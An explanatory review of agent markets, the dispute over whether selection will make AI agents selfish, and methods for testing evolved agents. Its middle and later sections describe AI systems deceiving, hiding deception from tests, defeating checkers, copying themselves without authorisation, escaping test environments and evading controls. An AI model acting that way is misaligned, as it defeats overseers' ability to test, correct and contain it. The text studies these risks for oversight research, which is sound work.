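Hiding winning prices, paying for quality and offering more types of job all had measurable effects in AI-Work. More ambitious proposals have been tested less. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy, to stop a crisis in one from spreading to the other. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

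Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that completely separating the agents from the human economy would make them useless to people. Partial separation is hard to achieve because it depends on many companies acting together, and it would not prevent collusion. Agents could still fix prices in their own currency, and pricing agents that sell to the public have to work in the human economy.

A second proposal addresses inequality between users, since people with more capable agents may get better deals. Each user would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

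For example, Ann and Ben each receive 100 credits. Ann values a fast processor at 80 credits and a dataset at 30, while Ben values them at 60 and 50. If the processor sells for 70 and the dataset for 40, Ann buys the processor and has 30 credits left, and Ben buys the dataset and has 60 left. Each values their own result at 110 and the other's at 90, so the outcome passes the test. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid more skilfully or make better use of what it buys. People without agents would also need another way to take part. Tomašev and colleagues argue for these designs but do not test them.

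In *Agent Exchange*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed auction system modelled on online advertising. A user describes a task, teams of agents called hubs compete for it, and the winning hub divides the work among its agents. Each step can use either an auction or direct assignment. The exchange would hold an auction when there are enough bidders for real competition and otherwise assign the work directly.

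To discourage dishonest bids, the auctions use a form of second-price rule, like the Vickrey auction. In the simplest case, the hub with the lowest asking price wins and receives the next-lowest asking price. But hubs can collude under this rule. If two hubs ask for 50 and 60, the winner receives 60, but if the losing hub asks for 100 instead, the winner receives 100. The two hubs could then take turns winning.

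Yang and colleagues suggest dividing payment by the Shapley value to prevent agents from free-riding on their teammates' work. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the team could form. Suppose agent A alone produces work worth 4, agent B alone produces 2, and together they produce 10. A adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so it receives 6. B adds 2 or 6, so it receives 4.

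Yang and colleagues tested their auction in a simulation that allocated tasks only once. Average quality was 0.934 with the auction, 0.929 with random assignment and 0.939 with two simpler rules, choosing the cheapest or the most capable agents. They report that the auction had a moderate advantage of 0.42 standard deviations over random assignment, but the averages and spreads they give imply less than 0.1. The simulation also assumed that all agents reported their abilities honestly, so it could not test whether the auction would discourage lying or collusion.

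## The dispute over whether AI systems will evolve selfish traits

Companies keep the AI agents that make money and drop the others, so the real economy also selects among agents, though no designer sets the payment rules. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this process will produce selfish agents and weaken human control. Philosophers and biologists have since disputed the argument, most recently in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2026.

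### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent or its copies spread, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't need selfish motives, any more than a cuckoo does when it lays eggs in another bird's nest. In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) reduced the argument to three claims: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish. With its supporting premises, the argument runs as follows:

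1. AI agents differ, because many developers build them and users adapt them to different tasks.
2. Developers copy agents with changes, so new agents resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents spread more than others because of what they do.
4. Competition between companies and between countries pushes people to give agents more autonomy and check them less, so safety measures have less influence on which agents spread.
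5. Agents that deceive, seek power and resist shutdown spread more than agents that don't.
6. The conditions that make altruism pay in nature, such as kinship and returned favours, will mostly be absent between people and highly capable AI.
7. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, and people will lose control of them.

Steps 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Whether AI development meets them is an empirical question, and it already does to some degree. How much AI designs will vary is open to question. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a forum post, argues that the cost of computing and the reliance on earlier models will confine developers to a tiny fraction of the possible designs. The post predicts that ruthless strategies would win an open contest among randomly chosen designs, but expresses doubt that anyone is building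 one.

Steps 4 to 6 are also empirical, and much less certain. Hendrycks supports step 5 by comparing an agent that never breaks the law with one that breaks it when it is unlikely to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it should usually do better. But its advantage depends on how often people catch it. Suppose breaking rules gives a variant 10% more copies each generation, and people find and delete a share *q* of them. The variant grows only if 1.1 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 1, so deleting just over 9% of the copies each generation would make it shrink. Whether companies would catch that many is an empirical question.

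### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 described natural selection as a matter of degree. His "Darwinian space" has a dimension for each feature that makes a process more or less like textbook natural selection. They include how faithful copying is, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Wild animals are close to the textbook case. An empire that grows without having offspring is further away, and so is a computer virus that only makes exact copies.

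Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the textbook case on several dimensions:

| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers make for a reason |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | Nobody chooses the criteria | Developers, customers and regulators choose them |

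Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important, because people who choose the selection criteria can favour any trait they like, even if the variation is random. The closest biological parallel is domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. Many dog breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. These populations had variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet they evolved the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

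In their view, current AI systems are domesticated. People decide which systems to develop and release, and they try to remove those that seem deceptive or power-seeking. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. But domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy.

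Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, the survivors might well seek dominance and resist shutdown. The philosophers call this "going feral", as when farm animals escape and breed on their own. They add that selection outside human control need not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan the traits of their successors. That is reassuring only if those systems aim to make their successors safe for people.

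Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, examines systems that design their own descendants and suggests that the risk is lower if copying depends on objective criteria rather than human judgement. An AI system can flatter or mislead a human judge. But it can also exploit loopholes in objective criteria, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when it defeated an automatic checker.

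### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, a PNAS paper of April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argued that human control over AI evolution may not last. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder setting, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

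In the ecosystem setting, they expect cheating, parasitism and deception, which have evolved even in very simple digital systems. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, their examples include Tierra, a software world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off other parasites, although nobody had selected for them. Such behaviour doesn't require much intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, points out that the rabies virus evolved to manipulate mammals without a brain of its own.

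Müller and colleagues also doubt that the breeder setting is as safe as domestication suggests. Farmers selected cattle for traits such as milk production, which did not help the cattle escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and evade control.

Imperfect control can also select for programs that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only half of a resistant variant, which starts as one program in 1,000. The variant makes up about 5% of the survivors after one clean-up and 71% after two. Far fewer programs remain, but most of those left are much harder to remove, and they can multiply again.

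AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms because they can inherit acquired traits. An agent can write what it has learned into the prompt or memory that its successors start with, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles that come from hammering. A language model could also speed up its evolution by predicting which functions it needs to copy itself, then finding and adding code that provides them. Stuff, a technology magazine, compares this to the way bacteria take up genes from each other.

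Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing and deliberate design make AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues expect them to make it fast and hard to control. Both can be right, because a process that has little in common with the evolution of wild animals may still produce dangerous systems quickly.

Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control over the copying of AI systems, and they say this control must be absolute and complete. They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two settings useful but want measurable thresholds for applying it. Complete control would be especially difficult for open-weight models, which people can download, copy and modify, and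 would seem to require severe limits on releasing them.

### The exchange of July 2026

In a letter to PNAS, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said the paper overstates how close it is. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of the argument, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had described as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determined which agents reproduced, and that no agent reproduced in the wild.

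Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody centrally controls open-weight models, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, which pulled breeds in different directions. With many breeders, one selfish type of AI should be less likely to take over everywhere. This reply works if the breeders want different things, but they may share a preference, for example for agents that finish tasks without asking permission.

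Boudry notes that developers have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them harder to control. The example shows that ability alone doesn't create a desire to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code and operate computers, because those skills, unlike skill at chess, would help an agent escape if it ever tried to.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail even while people control it. As systems become more complex, breeders can test only their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. In the rejoinder *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk. But breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes. They also made mistakes, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge one example, domesticated potatoes that turned poisonous.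 A farmer could throw away a bad crop, but the failures discussed in *Reply to Boudry* might not leave a second chance.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues would plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though COVID itself caused far more clots. He is open to a special rule for irreversible catastrophes, but questions whether the experts who predict such a catastrophe understand what it takes for a system to have goals of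 its own.

### Whether breeding can produce deception

Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. A system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including making varied copies of itself, which would move it from the breeder setting to the ecosystem setting. They note reports that current AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, and they regard this copying as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution, not a result of it.

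Boudry regards apparent deception in language models as imitation of human writing. A model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators leaves more offspring, but a language model that misleads someone after release gets no extra copies, as long as its developer ignores such episodes. If a company instead copied the sales agent prompts that won the most contracts, a lie that won a contract would help its prompt spread.

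Boudry and Friederich had also considered an agent that hides its selfishness to pass its developers' tests. They object that this scenario comes close to circular reasoning, since the agent must already be selfish to have anything to hide. A Darwinian explanation would have to show deception increasing over many generations without the developers effectively selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

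Charles Ofria's organisms in Avida evolved to copy themselves slowly only during the test, which shows that a population can defeat a test without any selfish motive. However, Ofria controlled only part of the selection. Because the organisms copied themselves, fast copying was still an advantage outside the test, as it would be in an ecosystem. Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it, which supports Boudry and Friederich's expectation that developers will respond. The experiment suggests that breeding is least reliable when a test penalises a trait that the rest of the environment rewards.

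### Whether selfishness explains the danger

Ramsey and Tao (2026) argue that selfishness is the wrong explanation of the danger. The two are worth separating because whether a trait is selfish in the evolutionary sense depends on how it affects copying, while its danger depends on how it affects people. Boudry and Friederich mention the genes of cocker spaniels, which one could describe as manipulating people into breeding more of the dogs. The description is harmless but explains nothing, since people breed them because they like floppy ears.

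A trait can also be dangerous without any drive for dominance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that developers select AI systems for usefulness and so make them submissive, even sycophantic. It warns that a chatbot could confirm a user's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Under Hendrycks's definition, such a chatbot is selfish if flattery helps it spread at its users' expense, though in the everyday sense it is close to the opposite. Part of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of "selfish".

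*Instrumental succession* similarly criticises the assumption that advanced AI systems will behave like organisms, especially humans. Dropping that assumption removes one reason to expect a struggle for dominance, but it doesn't show that the systems are safe. Agents that carry out harmful instructions perfectly, or take shortcuts that nobody checks, can do damage without caring about their own survival.

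### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that natural selection can work in software and that blind selection of AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects that some will probably get loose anyway, by accident or through malice. According to Stuff, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. They disagree about present conditions and how long these will last:

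| Question | Boudry and Friederich | Hendrycks, or Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls copying now? | Developers and other people who act as breeders | Many people, with no central control over open-weight models (Müller and colleagues) |
| How stable is that control? | Fairly stable unless systems go feral | Competition weakens it (Hendrycks), and so does selection for intelligence (Müller and colleagues) |
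| Do customers select for safety? | Largely, with help from regulators | Some select for engagement, speed to market or the ability to evade filters (Müller and colleagues) |

A reader commenting on Boudry's rejoinder pointed to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an escape is evidence that containment can fail, but it isn't evolution, which would require the escaped agents to keep making copies that inherit their differences.

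Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI rather than a final defeat, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a disease can kill a large share of a species without wiping it out. Boudry also mentions an exception, that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction, but thinks feral AI would differ because it would face competition from domesticated AI.

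### Whether market competition counts as breeding

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between firms is not blind selection, because people still decide what to build and buy. They point out that aviation became safer in a competitive market, where airlines that neglected safety could lose their reputation and customers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

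Both industries were strictly regulated, and Boudry and Friederich say that competition can improve safety when customers want it and the law enforces it. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works, but they see no reason why these difficulties would favour selfishness.

Whether a market counts as breeding depends on whether breeding requires controlling copying or choosing traits. In a market, people make the decisions that lead to copying, but nobody chooses the combined result. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders deliberately pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without intending to. Competition between AI firms includes both. A developer that tests for deception and discards deceptive models is selecting methodically.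 Customers who buy whichever agent gets the most done may be unconsciously selecting for the methods it uses.

Selection by customers favours safety only if the customers notice the harm and mind it. Air passengers do, because a crash would hurt them. But a shop that buys a pricing agent profits when the agent keeps prices high, while its shoppers pay more. If shops keep the most profitable agents, they may breed agents that collude, even though the shops control every copy. Buyers can also harm themselves by accident, as in the simulated arithmetic market, where accuracy collapsed without anyone choosing inaccurate agents.

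These examples support a weaker conclusion than Hendrycks's. They show how competition can favour agents that serve their owners at other people's expense, but not agents that resist their owners. Resistance would spread only if it brought an agent more copies or a longer life. This could happen if owners came to depend on an agent. For example, an agent that keeps a company's records in a form other agents can't easily use will be expensive to replace, so it may stay in service longer than a better agent. This trait would work like self-preservation even if the agent had no desire to survive, and the company might not notice it until it tried to switch.

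*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when natural selection would favour AI behaviour that benefits people. A lineage of agents that helps people must gain an advantage over lineages that don't, so mutual benefit between people and AI is not enough. If people can't direct that advantage accurately enough, selection won't favour any helpful behaviour.

Suppose helping people reduces a lineage's copies by 5%, and people give 10% more copies to lineages they believe are helpful. If they judge each lineage correctly with probability *q*, a helpful lineage gains (10*q* − 5)% on average and an unhelpful one gains 10(1 − *q*)%. The helpful lineage gains more only if people are right more than 75% of the time. Public accident records help passengers judge airlines, but a company choosing between two AI agents may see only the finished work and the price.

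## How to test agents shaped by selection

A company that judges two agents by their finished work and price can't tell which would deceive it. The right test depends on what the company wants to know. A test showing that honest agents can survive competition from deceivers does not show that they stay honest with new customers, or that the market made them honest.

### Invasion tests

An invasion test checks whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. A researcher fills a population with agents that play one strategy, adds a few that play another, runs the selection process and sees whether the second strategy spreads. The Bidding Arena study did not include an invasion test.

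Suppose honest agents earn 3 from each other and a deceiver earns 4 from an honest partner. A lone deceiver then does better than its neighbours, so deception spreads. If an auditor checks a share *q* of all dealings and fines each detected deception 5, the deceiver's average payoff falls to 4 − 5*q*, which is below 3 when *q* is above 20%. An auditor who recognises only half of the deceptions has to check more than 40%.

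The test should also check whether honest agents can invade a population of deceivers. Suppose an honest agent earns nothing from a deceiver, and two deceivers earn 2 each from each other. With audits at 30%, a lone deceiver among honest agents earns 2.5 and cannot invade. But in a population of deceivers, each deceiver earns 0.5 and a lone honest agent earns nothing, so it cannot invade either. Honest agents do better only once they make up more than half the population. An audit rate that keeps deceivers out of an honest population can therefore be too low to let honest agents spread among deceivers. In this example, that would take a rate above 40%.

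An invader can also take over by chance. In a population of 20, a single invader with no advantage takes over in one run out of 20, so one takeover doesn't prove that the invader had an advantage. The test also covers only the invaders that someone thought to try. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. One tournament brought back a randomly acting player in every phase to keep the population from settling. This was useful for disturbing the population, but it was a weak test of resistance to invaders, because random play isn't designed to exploit anyone.

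### Payoff tables from simulation

An invasion test is simple arithmetic when the payoffs are known, but in real systems they rarely are. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates them by simulation. The analyst picks a few strategies, simulates the combinations many times, and records the average payoffs, then looks for combinations in which no player would gain by switching strategies.

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, illustrate the method with three bidders who compete for three goods in successive auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next good would add to the value of its holdings. These are the average payoffs from 10,000 simulations:

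| Bids of the other two | Payoff for bidding 0.3 | Payoff for bidding 0.5 | Payoff for bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| Both 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Both 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If everyone bids 0.3, a bidder who switches to 0.5 drops from 51.5 to 44.2, so bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium. It is the only one in this game, but by a narrow margin. The most a player can gain by switching is its regret:

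*regret = best payoff available by switching − current payoff*

When everyone bids 0.5, the regret is only 0.1, and more simulations could conceivably reverse so small a difference.

The result also depends on the number of bidders. With five, each earns 37.6 when all bid 0.3, but a bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. Low bidding is stable among three agents but not among five, so a designer who tested only the three-agent market would draw the wrong conclusion about the five-agent one.

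The table also cannot show whether a bid of 0.2 would do even better, because it doesn't include that strategy. The number of line-ups to test grows quickly as strategies are added. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 16 algorithms, which can fill the seats of a four-player game in 65,536 ways, or 3,876 if the order of the seats doesn't matter.

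### Why one rating is not enough

Many researchers summarise a population by giving each agent an Elo rating, a number that originated in chess. If A has rating *a* and B has rating *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is

*1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))*

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The formula assumes that a single number can describe a player's skill. In rock-paper-scissors, the three pure strategies get equal ratings, so Elo predicts even odds for games whose results are certain.

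Elo can also fail when the agents have a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings that fit the first two figures predict that A beats C only 57% of the time.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, are common in at least one evolved population. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens, mostly against earlier versions of themselves, and had each pair among 50 of them play 500 games. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle. The highest-rated agent ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it won heavily against weak agents and lost to 11 of the other 49.

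Some of these circles may be due to luck, since many matches were close. But in 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin. If the ratings had been right, chance would have produced at most about five such results.

Near-copies of an agent distort ratings further, and evolved populations contain many of them. Suppose a population has one agent that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and eight that always play scissors. Rock beats eight of its nine opponents and paper beats only one, so rock looks far stronger than paper, even though paper always beats it. The ranking mostly reflects which lineage is common.

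### Ranking by long-run evolution

α-Rank handles cycles by replacing the rating with an imagined evolutionary process. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, describe it for games with any number of players. For a single population, it works as follows:

1. Simulations provide a table of payoffs between the agents.
2. The calculation starts from a population in which everyone is the same type of agent.
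3. A single mutant of another type appears. Individuals tend to copy those that earn more, and the parameter *α* sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.
4. The mutant's type takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears.
5. An agent's score is the share of time, in the long run, that the population consists of its type.

Suppose that each time a suitable mutant appears, B has a 0.3 chance of replacing A, C has a 0.1 chance of replacing B, and A has a 0.2 chance of replacing C. The time the population spends with each type is inversely proportional to that type's chance of being replaced, so the scores are 18% for A, 55% for B and 27% for C. A fourth agent that loses to all three would score close to zero.

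*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) explains how to read such scores. If one agent has nearly all the score, it beats most opponents. If several agents share it, they probably beat each other in a cycle. Testers should repeat the calculation on random resamples of the matches to get a range for each agent's score. If two agents' ranges overlap substantially, their order is unresolved. Resampling matters most when *α* is large, because the method then depends mainly on who beats whom, and a small error in one payoff can reverse a result.

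Omidshafiei and colleagues prefer this approach to ranking by Nash equilibrium because equilibria can be hard to compute, a game can have several, and evolving populations may never reach one. But a high score means only that an agent would spread under the imagined process. In the example of honest agents and deceivers, deceivers would get almost the whole score without audits.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

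An agent that has evolved among its relatives may behave differently among strangers. Melting Pot, a set of test environments developed mainly at DeepMind, checks for this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe more than 80 scenarios, most of which put agents in a familiar environment with unfamiliar partners. They compare the problem to that of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority or a large majority of the cars on the road.

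In "resident" scenarios, a few outsiders join a majority of tested agents, which shows whether the tested agents' cooperation survives. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the other agents' conventions. In a third type of scenario, copies of one agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

In these tests, agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped less well with unfamiliar social situations than agents trained to maximise their own. One possible reason is that restraint works only if everyone shows it. In one environment, apples stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare, so a few greedy strangers could ruin a harvest that restrained agents would have preserved. A designer who tested agents only with those they trained alongside might therefore rank the two types in the wrong order.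 Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring how much reward the strangers get, which could expose agents that do well by making others worse off.

The Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that wrote software to guide the same small model, Gemma 2, through situations such as haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. In the hidden scenarios, agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion or negotiation. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

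*Beyond the high score* (2025) uses results from a Melting Pot contest to estimate which cooperative abilities each agent has, based on its scores and the demands of each scenario. These estimates could help predict how an agent will behave in a new scenario, which an average score predicts poorly.

Agents that succeed within their population may not succeed outside it. Ananda Kumar tested the 20 best card-playing agents against two language models. The agents' ranking against each other had a slightly negative correlation with their ranking against the language models (−0.12 or −0.28, depending on how the ranking counted wins). Three agents that had trained more often against fixed outside opponents beat the language models most often, winning about 93% of games, but they ranked 16th, 17th and 20th among the trained agents. The population's champion won 92% against the language models, a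 negligible difference.

### Exploitability

Tests with a sample of strangers show how an agent does on average, but a hostile opponent will look for its weak point. Exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain by playing the best possible response to an agent's strategy. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Exploitability is 0 for an agent that plays all three moves equally often at random, and 1 for an agent that always plays rock.

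In a large game, nobody can calculate the best response to an agent, so a tester freezes the agent and trains an opponent against it. If the opponent learns to gain 0.1 per game, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.1. If the opponent finds no gain, the agent may still be exploitable, because a different search might find one. An agent with low exploitability can also do harm. For example, two pricing agents that punish every price cut may leave each other little to exploit while their customers overpay.

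### Working out whether selection was the cause

Finding that evolved agents share a disposition does not show that selection produced it. A neutral control, in which the program copies agents at random, separates selection from bias in the mutation operator. The comparison also needs repeated runs, because agents in one run are related. If *m* agents have a correlation of *r* with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent agents:

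*m / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

Twenty agents with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. Ten such runs contain 200 agents but are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones. This is close to the ten observations that Pilgrim and colleagues counted in the arithmetic market. Pilgrim and colleagues also gave every condition the same ten sets of questions, so that harder sums could not explain the differences.

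A test with too few runs can't support a firm conclusion. With three runs in each of two markets, there is a 10% chance that every run from one market will outscore every run from the other, even if the rules make no difference. With four runs each, the chance is about 3%, and with ten it is about one in 92,000. Ananda Kumar used each training recipe from only one random starting point, so the differences between their results could partly be due to luck.

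Changing one rule at a time shows which rule matters. Baum and Durdanovic did this when they changed only how the Hayek machine chose its winning bidder. To separate the effects of the fine and the token charge in the arithmetic experiment, researchers could run four markets: one with neither rule, one with only the fine, one with only the token charge, and one with both. The market with both would also show whether a fine for wrong answers can protect accuracy when tokens are expensive.

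Tracing lineages helps show whether a trait is common because selection repeatedly favored it or because one lucky ancestor had it. In the token market, the leading founder's descendants made up an average of 93% of the final population, compared with 47% in the market with fines and 32% without selection. A trait that arises in several lineages is better evidence of selection than one that a single founder passed on. If the cause is unclear, a researcher can rerun the experiment several times from the generation before the trait appeared.

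When agents inherit written prompts, researchers can also read what selection favoured, such as the demands for silence in the token market. But a striking phrase may have no effect on behaviour. A researcher can test this by deleting the phrase from an evolved prompt, adding it to an original one, and measuring whether behaviour changes in each case. Internal structure can also matter less than it appears to. Each of Ananda Kumar's agents combined two of six internal "experts", and the choice of experts varied a lot with the phase of the game, but using one expert instead of two changed only 1.3% to 2.7% of moves.

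### Language models as judges

Some dispositions, such as deceptiveness, are hard to count automatically, and people cannot read thousands of conversations. Researchers therefore use language models as judges and check a sample of the verdicts by hand. Ying and colleagues had two human experts review 50 sessions from the Bidding Arena. GPT-4o and the experts agreed closely about which turns were deceptive, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

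*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.86 means that the judges agreed on 93% of turns. GPT-4o's counts of false claims also correlated strongly with the experts' (0.89). But GPT-4o could see each bidder's true costs and abilities. A judge without such records has a much harder job, and these figures don't show how well it would do.

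A judge that works well where deception is common can mislead where it is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of deceptive turns and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 60% of turns are deceptive, 96% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are deceptive, it flags almost 6% of turns, and just 15% of those flags are correct. People can find the false alarms by checking the flagged turns, but to find missed deceptions they must also check a sample of the turns the judge passed.

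Asking agents about their own behaviour is less reliable than auditing them. Ying and colleagues compared agents' self-reports with the auditor's verdicts. Agents that had revised their strategies freely, or with advice to be honest, admitted every deception the auditor found. After advice to deceive, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%. In this small test of three models and ten scenarios, self-reports were least useful for agents advised to deceive, which most needed checking.

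### What clean results leave open

Even a perfect judge can only assess the behaviour that occurs during the test. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

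The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Charles Ofria's digital organisms copied themselves slowly only in the test environment, so they could have passed any number of trials there.

A score used to select agents stops being a fair test of them, even if no agent exploits it. Suppose 100 agents would each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and a designer tries each on 100 tasks. The luckiest will probably score about 62%, then about 50% on new tasks. Selection also favours any agent that has found a loophole in the score, so both luck and exploitation can inflate the winner's result.

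A held-out test avoids this problem at first because it plays no part in selection. But if the designer evolves 20 populations and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that test becomes part of selection. With the same numbers, luck alone would raise the chosen score to about 59%. Several Concordia teams reported much higher scores in the public scenarios they had used for development than in the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios.

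Safety tests can also select for agents that deceive only when they aren't being tested. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are honest, 98 deceive openly and two deceive only outside the test. Removing every agent that fails leaves 902 agents that all pass, including the two deceivers. If deceivers leave 10% more copies than honest agents in each generation, they become the majority after 65 generations, while every agent continues to pass. A designer can delay this by keeping some tests secret and replacing a test after using its results to choose which agents to copy.

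### Assessing whether a deployment can evolve

All these methods test agents that already exist. Rana and Singh propose examining the whole deployment for the ingredients of evolution before harmful traits appear. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would check for five properties:

- **Replication:** the system can create new instances of itself.
- **Inheritance:** prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
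- **Variation:** the system can rewrite, retrain or merge its components.
- **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, profits or the ability to evade controls affect which versions survive.
- **Access:** the system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

Inheritance, variation and selection closely match Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, while replication and access help determine whether the process could continue without people. The arithmetic market had all three of Lewontin's conditions, but the experimenters' program did all the copying and the agents could only submit answers. Rana and Singh give Continual Harness as a reason to start such assessments now, because it revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

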